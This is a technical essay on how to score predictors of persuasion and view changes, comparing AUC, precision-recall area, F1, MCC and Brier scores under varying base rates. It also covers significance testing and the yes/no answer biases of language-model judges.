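In *What makes you change your mind?*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) used the area under the precision-recall curve to score predictions of view changes in conversation. Groups of two to five people discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The predictors had to identify each remark that would make someone change their proposed answer. The researchers labelled the last remark by anyone else before the new proposal as the cause. This method is crude, and in one transcript it labels "yeah makes sense" as the cause of a change.

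The paper's introduction reports an "AUC" of 0.25 for the best predictor and 0.18 for two baselines, a bag-of-words model and always answering "yes". The best predictor is a modest improvement on the baselines, but a reader who assumed that "AUC" meant the area under the ROC curve would think it was far worse than chance.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the results section gives different baselines, 0.19 for the bag-of-words model and 0.07 for always answering "yes". We can't tell from the base rate which baselines are right. The 50 annotated conversations contain 262 changes of mind. If those conversations were of average length (28 remarks) and each change had a separate cause, about 19% of remarks would be positive, which is close to 0.18. But the scoring method merges neighbouring positives and counts a prediction as correct if it comes one remark early, so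 the score expected by chance may differ from the base rate.

The other predictors are a more useful comparison. One that used only how far the conversation had progressed scored 0.17. The best predictor based on text alone scored 0.23, and adding timing and the group's progress on the puzzle raised this to 0.25. Its precision and recall were both 30% at the cut-off where they were equal, so its F1 there was also 0.30. The text models were built on a language model from 2019, so these scores are of historical interest.

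Karadzhov and colleagues chose the area under the precision-recall curve because view changes were rare. Like many others, they cited Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper for the claim that the area under the ROC curve overstates performance in such cases.

### Which curve suits rare view changes?

Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given data set, ROC curves and precision-recall curves contain the same information. If one predictor's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two predictors differently only if the predictors' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich also wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when positives are rare, and they preferred precision-recall curves for such data.

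When the curves cross, the two areas can disagree sharply about which predictor is better. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first predictor has an ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the second has 0.875 and 0.038. The first ranks over half of the positives very highly but ranks the rest poorly. An evaluator with time to read only a few dozen messages would do better with the first, while one who must find nearly every persuasive message might do better with the second.

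Saito and Rehmsmeier made a fuller case for precision-recall. They simulated two predictors with the same ROC area, 0.8, but different precision-recall areas, because one put many more positives near the top of its ranking. They also retested five programs that search for a certain kind of gene, using 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054. The highest precision-recall area, 0.106, came from a program with an ROC area of only 0.772.

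These results show that readers can't determine precision from an ROC plot without the base rate, and that the ROC area can miss differences at the top of a ranking. They don't show that the ROC area rises just because positives are rare. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations, it stayed the same when they added negatives.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examined which errors each area penalises. Suppose we place the cut-off at the score of each view change in turn. Let F be the false positive rate at that cut-off, q the yes-rate (the share of all cases to which the predictor answers "yes") and b the base rate. Then:

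AUC = 1 − average of F

average precision = 1 − (1 − b) × average of F / q

Dividing by q makes a false positive count for more near the top of the ranking, where q is small, than further down, where q is larger.

Two pairs of neighbours among the eight replies are in the wrong order: the replies at 0.8 and 0.7, and those at 0.4 and 0.3. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, while swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.76. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any such mistake improves AUC by the same amount, but correcting one higher in the ranking improves average precision more.

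They conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, whatever the base rate. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and users act only on the top of the list, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUC when missed cases are serious, as in cancer screening, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the predictor.

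The last recommendation is more debatable than the theorem, because treating all mistakes equally is also a judgement about what matters. In a ranking of 1,000 replies, AUC gives the order of the 500th and 501st the same weight as the order of the first two, although hardly any user would read that far.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups with higher base rates, because most of the high scores belong to them. They simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% of cases positive, and repeatedly chose changes that raised the overall precision-recall area. This improved the ranking mainly within the first group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking worse within the second. Choosing changes by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. The effect was milder and less consistent on four real data sets, where base rates differed less between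 groups. In persuasion research, the groups might be topics. If posters give deltas more readily about films than about abortion, choosing predictors by precision-recall area could favour one that works well on films.

A search of over 1.5 million papers, aided by language models, found 424 that claimed precision-recall is better for rare positives. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common mistaken source was Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve, not the area under it. The distinction is fair, because a reader can see the whole trade-off between precision and recall in the curve, while the area weights it into a single number. But a poorly cited claim can still be right for some uses, so the theorem is the stronger argument against it.

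Richardson and colleagues tested the claim that AUC is inflated when positive cases are rare. They simulated three predictors of different quality on data sets of 10,000 cases, in which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each predictor's typical AUC was the same at all three base rates, while its area under the precision-recall curve changed greatly.

This stability holds only if the added negatives are as difficult as the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues added only very easy negatives to a real data set about antibodies, AUC rose towards 1 and the precision-recall area stayed the same. Adding five replies to the eight in the table, each with a score of 0.05 and no view change, raises AUC from 0.73 to 0.87 and leaves average precision at 0.72. AUC can therefore be misleadingly high on a forum full of comments that only say "thanks", because those comments are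 easy to reject.

For users who care mostly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. On the antibody data, an advanced model beat a simple one by 0.02 in full AUC but by 0.07 in partial AUC. The limit has to suit the application. In the earlier example with 1,000 replies, a false positive rate of 10% meant 95 false alarms, which may be too many to read.

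Recent papers still disagree about which area to prefer. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and calls the precision-recall area more informative than the ROC area for highly imbalanced data. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, follows McDermott and colleagues in treating neither area as universally preferable. It adds that neither area alone reflects the practical burden of false alarms. For a team that wants to send readers a short list of persuasive messages, precision at the length of that list is a more direct measure than either area.

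### Four measures as positives become rarer

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is another alternative to F1, although it does depend on a cut-off. It is the correlation between a predictor's yes-or-no answers and the real outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Unlike F1, it uses the true negatives and gives no credit for always answering "yes". In that case its denominator is zero, so it is strictly undefined, but researchers usually count it as 0.

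MCC still varies with the base rate. For the predictor with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, MCC is 0.35 when half of the cases are positive, 0.20 when 5% are, and 0.10 when 1% are.

In July 2026, Hermary and colleagues published a comparison of AUC, the precision-recall area, F1 and MCC. They scored random predictions while varying the share of positives from 99% to 1%. The average AUC and MCC stayed at the chance level, while the precision-recall area followed the share of positives.

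Random AUCs varied a lot, however. In the most extreme cases, those above 0.5 averaged about 0.75, so a random predictor could reach that score by luck. We would expect this from a test set with a single positive, where a random predictor's AUC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A random predictor's AUC varies much less in larger samples. With m positives, n negatives and no ties, its standard deviation is √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)), which is 0.04 for 50 view changes among 1,000 replies. Tan and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.54 for predicting from posts alone. If 30% of their test posts were positive, that is about 2.5 standard deviations above chance by the same formula.

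Hermary and colleagues also calculated the four measures for every combination of recall and true negative rate. When the share of positives fell from 50% to 5%, AUC didn't change, but the precision-recall area fell by at least 0.2 for most combinations. For predictors better than chance, MCC moved towards the chance level. Each combination describes a single cut-off, so these AUC results apply to one-point curves and are weaker evidence about predictors with graded scores.

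The measures agreed closely on data sets with 10% to 28% positives but less on those with under 6%, where F1 and AUC agreed least. The choice of measure therefore matters most when positives are rare, as in the University of Zurich's human replies, of which 2.7% succeeded.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A good ranking isn't enough for someone who needs to know how likely a message is to change a view. That requires calibration, which researchers check by grouping cases with similar forecasts and comparing each group's average forecast with the share that turned out positive. Predictor A below is the one that sorted 1,000 replies into three groups in the earlier example about choosing a cut-off. Predictor B, also invented, sorts them into the same groups but attaches different probabilities:

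| Replies | View changes | Predictor A's forecast | Predictor B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 30% | 60% |
| 850 | 17 (2%) | 2% | 10% |

Both predictors put the replies in the same order, so they have the same AUC (0.85) and the same average precision (0.41). But only A is calibrated. Its forecasts add up to 77 expected view changes, which is the actual number, while B's add up to 190.

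The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures this kind of error. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the view changed, 0 if not), so lower is better. For a forecast of 90%, the squared gap is 0.01 if the view changed and 0.81 if it didn't. A scores 0.050 and B scores 0.069.

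Both numbers look excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, but that is mostly because view changes are rare. Forecasting the base rate b for every reply gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.071 here and would be just 0.01 at a base rate of 1%. The Brier skill score makes the comparison explicit:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of always forecasting the base rate)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that do only as well as always predicting the base rate. A's skill score is 0.30 and B's is 0.03, so B's exaggerated probabilities make its forecasts barely better than the base rate, despite its useful ranking. If B forecast 20% instead of 10% for the largest group, its skill score would fall to −0.28, but its AUC would still be 0.85.

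Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful either. A predictor that forecasts 7.7% for every reply in this example would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it couldn't help anyone choose between two messages. The Brier score improves both when forecasts match the observed frequencies and when they separate likely view changes from unlikely ones. Reporting AUC alongside it helps readers see whether a predictor is weak at calibration or at separating likely changes from unlikely ones.

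This matters for language models that rate their own confidence, since a rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't guarantee that 70% of the posters with that rating change their minds. Miscalibration is often easy to fix. If a team checks a separate sample with known outcomes and finds that only 60% of the replies B rated at 90% succeed, it can replace 90% with 60% in future forecasts. Replacements that keep the replies in the same order can greatly improve the Brier score but can't change the AUC, so a predictor that ranks replies badly needs better information or a better model.

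## How the base rate distorts comparisons between predictors

F1 can rank two predictors one way on one data set and the opposite way on another, even if neither predictor gets better or worse. Suppose predictor A finds 80% of view changes and wrongly flags 40% of the other replies. Predictor B is more cautious, finding only 40% of view changes but wrongly flagging just 5% of the others. These would be their results on two sets of 1,000 replies (all figures invented):

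| Data set | Predictor | View changes found | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 view changes | A | 400 | 200 | 67% | **0.73** |
| 500 view changes | B | 200 | 25 | 89% | 0.55 |
| 50 view changes | A | 40 | 380 | 10% | 0.17 |
| 50 view changes | B | 20 | 48 | 30% | **0.34** |

### Why the ranking reverses

Both rankings are correct. On the balanced set, choosing A over B finds 200 more view changes but adds 175 false positives, which is worthwhile for most purposes. On the other set, it finds 20 more view changes but adds about 330 false positives. Someone who has to read every flagged message would therefore read about 17 more false positives for each additional view change found. A team that picks A because it ranked higher on balanced data could end up using the worse predictor.

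*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) examines how precision depends on the ratio of positive to negative cases. The relationship is simplest when written as the number of true positives per false positive:

true positives / false positives = (recall / false positive rate) × (view changes / other replies)

Recall divided by the false positive rate is 2 for A and 8 for B, so at every base rate B has four times as many true positives per false positive as A, and therefore higher precision. A has higher recall. F1 ranks predictors by recall when nearly all cases are view changes and by precision when almost none are, so A scores higher in the first case and B in the second. The order can reverse only if one predictor has higher recall and the other has higher precision.

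If R is recall and F is the false positive rate, A and B have the same F1 when the number of other replies per view change is:

(R of A − R of B) / (R of B × F of A − R of A × F of B)

Here that is 3.3, which corresponds to a base rate of 23%.

AUC calculated from these yes-or-no answers is 0.70 for A and 0.675 for B at any base rate, so A always ranks higher. That ranking may not be useful, because few people searching for 50 persuasive replies among 1,000 would want A's 380 false positives.

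A and B could be the same predictor with two different cut-offs, since both points can lie on one ROC curve. The reversal would then mean only that the best cut-off is higher when view changes are rare. If two predictors give scores, it is fairer to choose the best cut-off for each at the base rate of interest before comparing their F1 scores.

Real models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues report how often each of eight models wrongly accepted or rejected a reply when playing the poster. On their balanced data, GLM-4.7 had a recall of 38% and a false positive rate of 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 84% and 75%. These rates give F1 scores of 0.46 for GLM and 0.65 for Gemini. If the rates stayed the same, GLM would score higher than Gemini at base rates below about 12%, and at 6.7% it would lead by 0.15 to 0.14. That lead has little practical value, because always answering "yes"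 would score 0.13. On the balanced data, always answering "yes" would score 0.67, which is higher than either model.

Which prompt scores better can also depend on the base rate. When Gemini judged the same replies as an outside observer, its recall fell to 24% and its false positive rate to 17%, and its F1 on the balanced data fell from 0.65 to 0.34. By the same calculation, the two prompts would have equal F1 scores at a base rate of about 5%, and the observer prompt would score slightly higher below that.

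Arnaudo and colleagues found a smaller shift of this kind when they told a language model that the exchanges came from ChangeMyView and explained what a delta was. Recall rose from 38% to between 43% and 46%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 31% to between 36% and 38%. The model answered "yes" more often but became no better at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones. On their balanced data, this change would still raise F1 from 0.45 to about 0.49.

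### How base rates come to differ unnoticed

Readers could allow for these effects if every score came with its base rate. The base rate often depends on data preparation steps that have no obvious connection to the score.

The clearest case is when researchers discard negative examples. In *Have You Been Convinced?*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) predicted whether a ChangeMyView thread would end in a delta. Of the 1,822 threads that met their criteria, 327 (18%) did. To save computing costs, they sampled 250 threads with a delta and 250 without. This raised the base rate to 50%, and raised the F1 score for always predicting a delta from 0.30 to 0.67.

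Researchers also raise the base rate when they drop discussions without a delta. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, did this and also dropped discussions with fewer than ten replies. In their test data, 1,157 of 59,161 comments (2.0%) earned a delta. Fewer than half of the forum's discussions contain a delta, so keeping the rest would probably have at least halved the rate. This selection also can't be applied to a new discussion, because nobody knows yet whether any comment in it will earn a delta.

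The length of discussions also affects the base rate. For a study with human annotators, Guo and colleagues chose discussions with around 50 comments, compared with about 90 on average in their main data. The base rate rose to 3%, presumably because the deltas were spread over fewer comments.

*Attentive Interaction Model* (Jo, Poddar and colleagues, 2018) uses only comments that the poster answered. In its training data, which covers January 2013 to early May 2015, 4.4% of comments earned a delta. In its test data, from the following four months, 6.9% did. A predictor with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10% would have an F1 of 0.22 at a base rate of 4.4% and 0.29 at 6.9%. A team that tested it in both periods might wrongly conclude that it had improved.

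The same ambiguity can hide a real decline in performance. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for detecting card fraud whose area under the precision-recall curve fell over time while fraud became rarer. Its operators couldn't tell from the area alone whether the system had got worse.

Splitting the data by topic has a similar effect. Jo and colleagues trained their predictor on the seven topics where posters gave deltas most readily, then tested it on those topics and on 13 others. The base rate was 6.9% on the seven topics and 5.8% on the other 13, so F1 would have fallen somewhat on the unfamiliar topics even if the predictor had worked equally well there. They used AUC, which avoids this problem.

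The base rate can differ between training and test data within one study. Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, predicted whether a poster would give any delta. Their published counts imply that 34% of posters did so in the training data and 67% in the test data. Their main score was again AUC, which doesn't use a cut-off. But a cut-off that suited the training data would probably have been too high for the test data, where most posters changed their minds.

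Changing who provides the labels also changes the base rate. When Guo and colleagues tested their predictor on the annotated discussions, it had an AUC of 0.85 and an average precision of 0.23. When they replaced the posters' deltas with the annotators' judgements of which comments were persuasive, AUC fell to 0.78 but average precision rose to 0.32, which they attribute to the larger number of positives. A reader who saw only average precision would think the predictor matched the annotators' judgements better than the posters', even though its ranking had become worse.

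Comparisons with data from outside ChangeMyView are even harder. In the group conversations about a logic puzzle described earlier, perhaps 19% of remarks led someone to change their answer, almost ten times the rate in Guo and colleagues' data.

### ChangeMyView studies side by side

The table also includes a study by Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*. They had language models rate replies on eight qualities, such as how interesting or shareable they were, then trained a separate predictor to predict from those ratings which replies had earned a delta.

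The base rates for Jo, Guo and Al-Khatib are the number of positive test cases divided by the total. "Missing" means the paper gives no base rate. Each score is the best its paper reports for the task, except Arnaudo and colleagues' score, which is for the prompt that didn't name the forum.

| Study | What the predictor judges | Base rate | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | A comment the poster answered, on seven topics | 6.9% | AUC | 0.72 |
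| Jo and colleagues | The same, on 13 other topics | 5.8% | AUC | 0.70 |
| Guo and colleagues | Any comment in a discussion with a delta | 2.0% | AUC; average precision | 0.90; 0.27 |
| Guo and colleagues | The same, only comments the poster answered | missing | AUC; average precision | 0.73; 0.31 |
| Al-Khatib and colleagues | A comment, with failures chosen for similar length | 52% | accuracy | 61.1% |
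| Al-Khatib and colleagues | Whether the poster will give any delta | 67% | AUC | 0.62 |
| Hoang and colleagues | A reply from a matched pair | 50% | accuracy | 82.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | A reply, with failures chosen at random | 50% | accuracy | 58.9% |
| Arnaudo and colleagues | A reply, with failures chosen for similar vocabulary | 50% | accuracy | 53.6% |
| Freeborn and colleagues | An unfinished discussion | missing | F1 | 0.776 |
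| Bhargava and colleagues | A whole thread | 50% | F1; AUC | 0.57; 0.56 |

The two most comparable results are Jo and colleagues' AUC of 0.72 and Guo and colleagues' 0.73. Both cover only comments that the poster answered, a restriction Guo and colleagues adopted to allow the comparison. But one team tested on the topics with the most persuadable posters and the other left out discussions without a delta, so the difference of 0.01 doesn't show which predictor is better. Both predictors, like those of Al-Khatib and colleagues, predate current language models, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

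Guo and colleagues' AUC of 0.90 for all comments is far higher than 0.73 at least partly because the extra cases are easier. They apparently include the poster's own comments, since one of the predictor's features records whether the poster or a challenger wrote each comment. A poster's own comment can't earn the poster's delta, so a predictor can rule it out from authorship alone. AUC was 0.73 with features of the text alone and 0.84 with features of the context alone, such as who wrote a comment and how early it came.

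Average precision, by contrast, rises from 0.27 for all comments to 0.31 for those the poster answered, though Guo and colleagues mark the two figures as not comparable. The base rate for answered comments is missing, but with about 1.7 deltas and 10 answered comments per discussion, it would be roughly 17%. Random scores would then have an average precision of about 0.17 on the answered comments and only 0.02 on all comments, so 0.31 is a much smaller improvement over chance than 0.27.

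Accuracy is easier to compare when the base rate is always 50%, provided that the cases are also equally hard. Al-Khatib and colleagues report that a predictor using only the number of words was right 66% of the time on the older ChangeMyView data, but 51.9% of the time on their own data, where they had chosen failures similar in length to the successes. Answering "yes" to everything in their data would have scored 51.7%. The single-reply scores of 58.9% and 53.6% need the same caution, because Arnaudo and colleagues' failures used similar words to the successes, which probably made them harder to recognise than Chen and colleagues' random ones. The two teams also tested different models.

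Hoang and colleagues used the pairs that Tan's team assembled in 2016, so their results can be compared with other work on those pairs. When they simply asked three language models to pick the winner, accuracy was between 56.9% and 64.9%, in line with the 56.94% that Arnaudo and colleagues found in the same task. Hoang and colleagues' final predictor reached 82.7%, while no other score on these pairs described so far is above about 66%.

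The result needs a check before anyone treats it as the new standard. The language models rated both replies of a pair in one prompt, and Labruna's team found that models tend to favour the second of two replies regardless of content. If the successful reply usually had the same position in the prompt, position alone could have made the ratings predict which reply succeeded. Repeating the ratings with the order reversed, or with one reply per prompt, would show whether this happened.

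Comparing Al-Khatib and colleagues' AUC of 0.62 with the 0.54 that Tan's team reported is more informative. Both teams predicted whether a poster would give any delta, and AUC allows for their different base rates. Al-Khatib and colleagues kept only posters with enough earlier activity on Reddit, who might have been easier to predict. However, a predictor that used only the words of the post had an AUC of 0.52 on their data, so the posts themselves were no easier. Most of the gain seems to come from using personality traits, which the team estimated from what the posters had written earlier.

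The two F1 scores can't be compared. Freeborn and colleagues report 0.776 without stating the base rate, although their Brier skill scores imply it was about 36% or 64%. Bhargava and colleagues report 0.57, which is worse than the always-yes baseline if it is the F1 for view changes. If it is macro-F1, it beats that baseline, which would score only 0.33. Their AUC of 0.56 is easier to interpret, and means the predictor was slightly better than chance.

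### Recalculating F1 at a common base rate

If a paper reports recall and the false positive rate, readers can use the earlier formula to calculate F1 at any base rate. Siblini and colleagues proposed an equivalent method, which multiplies the number of false positives by a factor that corrects for the difference in base rates. They call this "calibration", but it is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. In simulations where the base rate fell from 50% to 0.1%, the ordinary F1 of the best possible predictor changed greatly, while the adjusted F1 hardly changed. On fraud data, they also tested an older method that discards random cases until the base rate is right, repeats this many times and averages the results. The two methods gave almost the same area under the precision-recall curve, but the formula needs only one calculation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same adjustment for F1.

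The adjustment still requires choosing a base rate. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) includes a "skew-insensitive" version of F1, 2R / (R + F + 1), where R is recall and F is the false positive rate. This is the ordinary formula with the base rate set to 50%. It gives a predictor the same score on any data set, but it would always rank A above B, which is wrong for anyone whose messages rarely change a view.

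Siblini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments. They ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 data sets by several measures. Most of the data sets were fairly balanced, and on those the measures gave largely similar rankings. On the four where fewer than 1% of cases were positive, different measures often ranked different models first, and F1 adjusted to a reference rate of 50% gave rankings closer to AUC's than to ordinary F1's. Four data sets is a small sample, but the result matches what the formula predicts. The team recommends a reference rate close to the real one. For a predictor of view changes, that means the rate expected where people will use it, which may be far from the rate in any published data set.

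Even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same at the new base rate, as the formula assumes, a small test set can make the adjusted F1 very uncertain. For example, on a balanced set of 500 replies, a predictor might have a recall of 40% and wrongly flag 5% of the 250 unsuccessful replies. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2.3% to 7.7%. At a base rate of 2%, there are 49 unsuccessful replies for every successful one, so small changes in the false positive rate have a large effect on F1. The adjusted F1 is 0.21, but it ranges from 0.15 to 0.32 across that interval, even with recall held fixed. A balanced set of this size is therefore a poor basis for forecasting performance on rare view changes.

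### Baselines and cut-offs

Reporting the always-yes baseline is easier than recalculating F1 and requires only the base rate. But the ratio of F1 to the baseline isn't a fair way to compare predictors on different data sets, because the same predictor's ratio rises as view changes become rarer.

Choosing the cut-off on separate data keeps a lucky choice from inflating F1, but the cut-off will suit the test data only if the two datasets have the same base rate. If their base rates differ, researchers can correct the predicted probabilities first.

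Suppose a predictor trained on balanced data gives a reply a 60% chance of changing the poster's view, or odds of 3 to 2. If 19 replies fail for every one that succeeds in actual use, the corrected odds are 3 to 38, or a chance of about 7%. A cut-off of 0.5 on the uncorrected scores would flag this reply as a probable success. The correction works only if the original probabilities were calibrated and only the base rate has changed. Each view change held back to choose the cut-off also leaves one fewer for testing the predictor.

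### Why the number of view changes limits precision

Rare view changes also make scores less certain. The uncertainty in recall depends on how many real view changes the test data contains. If a predictor finds 40 of 100 real view changes, its recall is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 50%. Adding unsuccessful replies to the test data narrows the interval for the false positive rate but not the one for recall.

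This uncertainty carries over to F1. Suppose predictor B is tested on 100 view changes and 1,900 other replies, and wrongly flags 95 of the other replies. Its F1 is 0.34 if it finds 40 view changes, but 0.27 if it finds 30 and 0.41 if it finds 50. A published lead of 0.05 on data of this size could easily be due to chance. Halving the interval for recall would require 400 view changes, which means labelling 20,000 comments at a base rate of 2%.

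In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in persuasive comments, only 2.3% of the manually annotated comments had earned a delta, too few for a reliable analysis. The researchers therefore used trained models to label 963,253 comments, which introduced some labelling errors but gave them many more comments with deltas to analyse.

Language models may answer differently when asked again, which can add variation to their scores. When Chen and colleagues ran their experiment three times, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer every time for 94.5% of replies, but MiniMax-M2.5 did so for only 58.5%. A confidence interval from one run doesn't show how much the score would change in another run.

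### Replies to the same person

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that cases are independent, but replies to the same poster aren't, and neither are repeated conversations with the same participant. For example, a predictor that misjudges a poster may get every reply to that poster wrong.

Guo and colleagues' test data has about 85 unsuccessful comments per discussion. If errors on comments in the same discussion had a correlation of 0.05 (an assumed figure), the standard error of the false positive rate would be √(1 + 84 × 0.05), or about 2.3, times as large as the usual formula gives, because that formula assumes independent errors. The 58,004 unsuccessful comments would then give only as much precision as about 11,000 independent ones. The standard error of recall would grow less, since there are only 1.7 successful comments per discussion.

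One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples posters instead of replies. A program draws posters at random from the test data, with replacement, until it has as many as the test data contains. Each time it draws a poster, it includes all the replies to that poster. It then calculates F1 on the whole sample. After the program has repeated this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the F1 scores form a confidence interval.

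Resampling posters doesn't account for challengers who write in many discussions, whose comments may also resemble each other. *ARGUS* accounts for both repeated posters and repeated challengers by including a separate term for each original poster and each comment author in its statistical model. The paper uses this model to estimate whether storytelling is associated with deltas, but posters and challengers also recur in the data used to compare predictors.

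### Comparing predictors on the same cases

Two predictors should also judge the same cases, because some of the luck then affects both equally. Suppose the first finds 40 of 100 view changes and the second finds 48. Each recall has an interval of about 10 points either way, so the difference looks like it could be chance. But if the second found 38 of the first's 40 and 10 others, they disagree on only 12 view changes, and the second is right on 10 of them. Two equally good predictors would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If they instead disagreed on 48 view changes, with the second right on 28 and the first on 20, the recalls would be the same, but equally good predictors would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

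This calculation is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one predictor is right and the other is wrong. Guo and colleagues used it to compare their predictor with a simpler one that judged each comment separately, and found a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). But in data like theirs, 98% of comments are unsuccessful, so the result may mostly reflect those comments. It shows that the two predictors make different errors, but not that one has a higher F1 or average precision. To test a difference in F1, a team can bootstrap by poster, scoring both predictors on each resampled set and recording the difference.

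Jo and colleagues compared AUCs with the DeLong test, which accounts for both predictors judging the same comments. Their predictor had an AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.709 for a simple baseline using word frequencies. With 509 view changes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.72 at about ±0.026, so separate intervals would have largely overlapped. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in the DeLong test. This is still weak evidence that the more complex predictor is better, because the test treats 7,356 comments from 638 discussions as independent, and the baseline did slightly better on the 13 other topics.

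## Comparing predictors of different size

Developers measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models do better on most tasks, but in two studies from 2026, a model with 8 billion parameters got a higher F1 for predicting view changes than one with 70 billion. The smaller model may be better at judging persuasion, or it may score higher only because it answers "yes" more readily.

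### The hidden cut-off in a one-word answer

A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" in one word still computes a probability for each possible next token. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model answers "yes" whenever "yes" is more probable than "no", which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 on the model's score. The cut-off is the same for every model, but the scores are rarely calibrated, so one model might answer "yes" for 2% of replies and another for 60%. A researcher who sees only the printed words can't tell how close each decision was.

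Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates the two things that determine such answers. Sensitivity is how well the scores distinguish real cases from others, and the criterion is the cut-off. If the scores of both kinds of reply follow bell curves with the same spread, sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

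d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. These formulas give a rough AUC even for a predictor that outputs only "yes" or "no".

On balanced data, Chen and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.46 for GLM-4.7 and 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the two models' error rates give almost the same d′ (0.31 for GLM and 0.32 for Gemini) and the same implied AUC (0.59). Nearly all of the difference in F1 comes from how often the models answered "yes". The observer prompt nearly halved Gemini's F1 but lowered its implied AUC only to 0.57.

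Cacioli (2026) makes the general point in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with identical AUCs can have very different criteria and therefore need different remedies. A model with a badly placed criterion needs a new cut-off, while one with low sensitivity needs better training or better information.

The form of the question can also shift the criterion. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tested whether models apply a user's stored preferences in the right cases. Some prompts asked only for a decision on whether to apply the preferences, and others also asked for a full answer. When a full answer was also required, correct and mistaken applications generally increased together. A loss of sensitivity would usually have reduced the correct ones, so the pattern suggests a shift in criterion.

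The evidence suggests that models do not become consistently more or less cautious as they get larger, so researchers cannot correct for caution based on size. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and found that neither size nor release date predicted the pattern of biases.

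Huang asked the models pairs of opposite questions about moral dilemmas, such as whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. A consistent model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91. Most of it (−0.70) was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08. But when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such preference among the models. The biases may not be the same size in persuasion as in moral questions, but the results show that recent models still have them.

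### A weaker predictor with a higher F1

Suppose that 10% of replies change the poster's view and that two predictors have bell-curve scores as above. The stronger has an AUC of 0.65 (d′ = 0.54) and the weaker an AUC of 0.57 (d′ = 0.25). If a cut-off gives a false positive rate of F, recall is Φ(d′ + z(F)), and F1 follows from the earlier formula:

| False positive rate | Recall, stronger | F1, stronger | Recall, weaker | F1, weaker |
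|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.07 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.17 | 8% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 23% | 0.22 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.24 | 39% | 0.19 |

The stronger predictor has the higher F1 in every row, where both predictors have the same false positive rate. But if each predictor uses its own hidden cut-off, a test may compare them at different false positive rates. With a false positive rate of 1%, the stronger predictor says "yes" to 1.3% of replies and has an F1 of 0.07. With a false positive rate of 30%, the weaker one says "yes" to 31% and has an F1 of 0.19, which is higher than the stronger one's unless the stronger one's false positive rate is above about 7%. The weaker predictor's F1 is still only slightly better than the 0.18 it would get by always answering "yes".

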